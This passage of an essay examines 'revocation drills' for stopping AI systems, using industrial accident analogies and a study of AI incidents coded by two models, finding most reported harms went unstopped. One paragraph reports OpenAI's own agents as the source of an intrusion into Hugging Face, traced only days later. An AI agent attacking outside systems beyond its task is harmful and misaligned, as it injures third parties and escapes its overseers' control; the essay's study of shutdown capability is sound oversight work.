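A court may object to a suspension order that is too broad. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil disaster, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the order, partly because the government had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government replaced it with a second order that had much the same effect. If an agency failed a revocation drill for its benefits model, the result would be evidence about that particular system, so an authority would not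 have to suspend every other agency's model too.

A system can also become dangerous again after it has stopped. In July 2013, an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and set too few hand brakes to hold it without the air brakes. When the lead locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. That left no locomotive running to supply the air brakes, and their pressure leaked away. The train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

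Canadian and US regulators responded with rules for securing unattended trains. The equivalent for an AI system is to check that it stays off after the engineers leave.

### Incidents in which nothing stopped the system

For his incident study, Perez used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop the coding rules. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then each coded the remaining 1,400 without seeing the other's answers.

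The models classified the incidents by whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez set the procedure for settling disagreements before applying it to the whole collection, and decided many of the harder cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

In 972 of these incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. An apology, a later software update or a withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. Private organisations made 76 of the 241 stops, government bodies 58, courts 41, platforms or cloud providers 34, and automatic technical controls 32.

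Australia's "robodebt" case is especially similar to that of the benefits agency. The government's system issued false debt notices to people who had received benefits. The government had already stopped raising debts this way when a court set aside one of them in 2019. In the US, by contrast, courts continued to use COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, after journalists had documented racial bias in its scores. Perez codes that case as having no stop.

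Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone had a way to stop the system but did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing, which he classed as legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and technical means in 126.

| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technical means missing | Share missing authority |
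|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

The more autonomous a system was, the more often people lacked the technical means to stop it. People lacked the authority to stop it in 87% of these cases for systems with no autonomy, but in only 14% for agents acting over several steps with little supervision. Even so, people stopped agents more often, in 32% of all incidents involving them, compared with 18% for systems with no autonomy. The evidence does not show whether people were more cautious about the agents or the agents were more dangerous.

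The 80% figure covers only reported harms. The database is unlikely to include cases where an agency quietly stopped a faulty model before it harmed anyone, and it is skewed towards recent, highly visible cases such as deepfakes.

The split between authority and technical means is less certain. Perez's rules automatically classed harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms as lacking legal authority, on the grounds that the main thing missing was a duty to remove the content. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If those cases had counted as technical gaps, the share missing authority would have fallen from 80% to about 41%. That is an extreme alternative, but it shows how much the result depends on one choice of category.

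There is also no measure of how well the models agreed on this split. On the simpler question of what had stopped the system, they agreed in about 80% of cases before Perez resolved the differences. When he rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed, he changed five. The finding that most reported harms continued without a stop is better supported. This happened in 83% of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically and that needed no later correction.

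### What a drill can change

Drills are most likely to help where the technical means of switching off a system are missing or untested. The benefits agency found in a rehearsal that its release tool would restart the model, so it could fix the fault before any claimant was harmed. Drills can also expose procedural gaps, such as a deputy who has left or a partner that has not agreed to clear its cache. After a drill, someone still has to pay for the repair or persuade the partner to sign.

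A drill cannot create legal authority. In Perez's study, "missing authority" often means that nobody could compel an operator to switch off a system that the operator could stop. The two models disagreed about whether to call such a stop "available" in 273 of the 972 incidents without a stop.

The benefits agency can change its rules to give its official the power to stop the system, and a drill will show whether staff accept her order. But if the agency refuses to stop a harmful system, even a perfect drill record won't let claimants force it to. They would need a regulator or court with the authority to intervene. A failed drill might give them evidence, if the agency has to disclose the result.

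A drill also cannot make anyone notice harm. The scenario gives the official an alert and a batch of odd refusals, but in a real incident there may be no alert, and the refusals may look ordinary. In the July attack on Hugging Face, the company's security team detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, as Perez recounts. A drill that began with an order to stop those agents would not have taught OpenAI how to trace the attack sooner.

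People may not act even when they know about a problem. The 340 incidents with an unused stop suggest that a working control is not enough. Practice may make an official less hesitant to order a stop, since she knows what will happen next. It may also make her more cautious if the last drill left 9,000 people waiting.

Perez's study reports whether a stop occurred and what caused it, but does not compare stop times at organisations with and without drills. It therefore cannot show whether organisations that hold drills stop real failures faster. The case for revocation drills rests on the faults they can reveal, not on any measured improvement in real stops.

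Comparing organisations that hold drills with those that don't would require records of many real stops. Suppose half of real stops take too long at organisations without drills and 30% do at those with them. Researchers would need about 93 real stops from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. An agency that orders two real stops a year would take more than 45 years to supply one group, so researchers would have to pool records from many institutions.

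Organisations would also have to measure stop time in the same way and report failures. Those that hold drills probably also have more staff and better monitoring, which could make their stops faster even if the drills had no effect. Researchers could reduce this problem by having similar institutions introduce drills at different times and comparing their real stops before and after.
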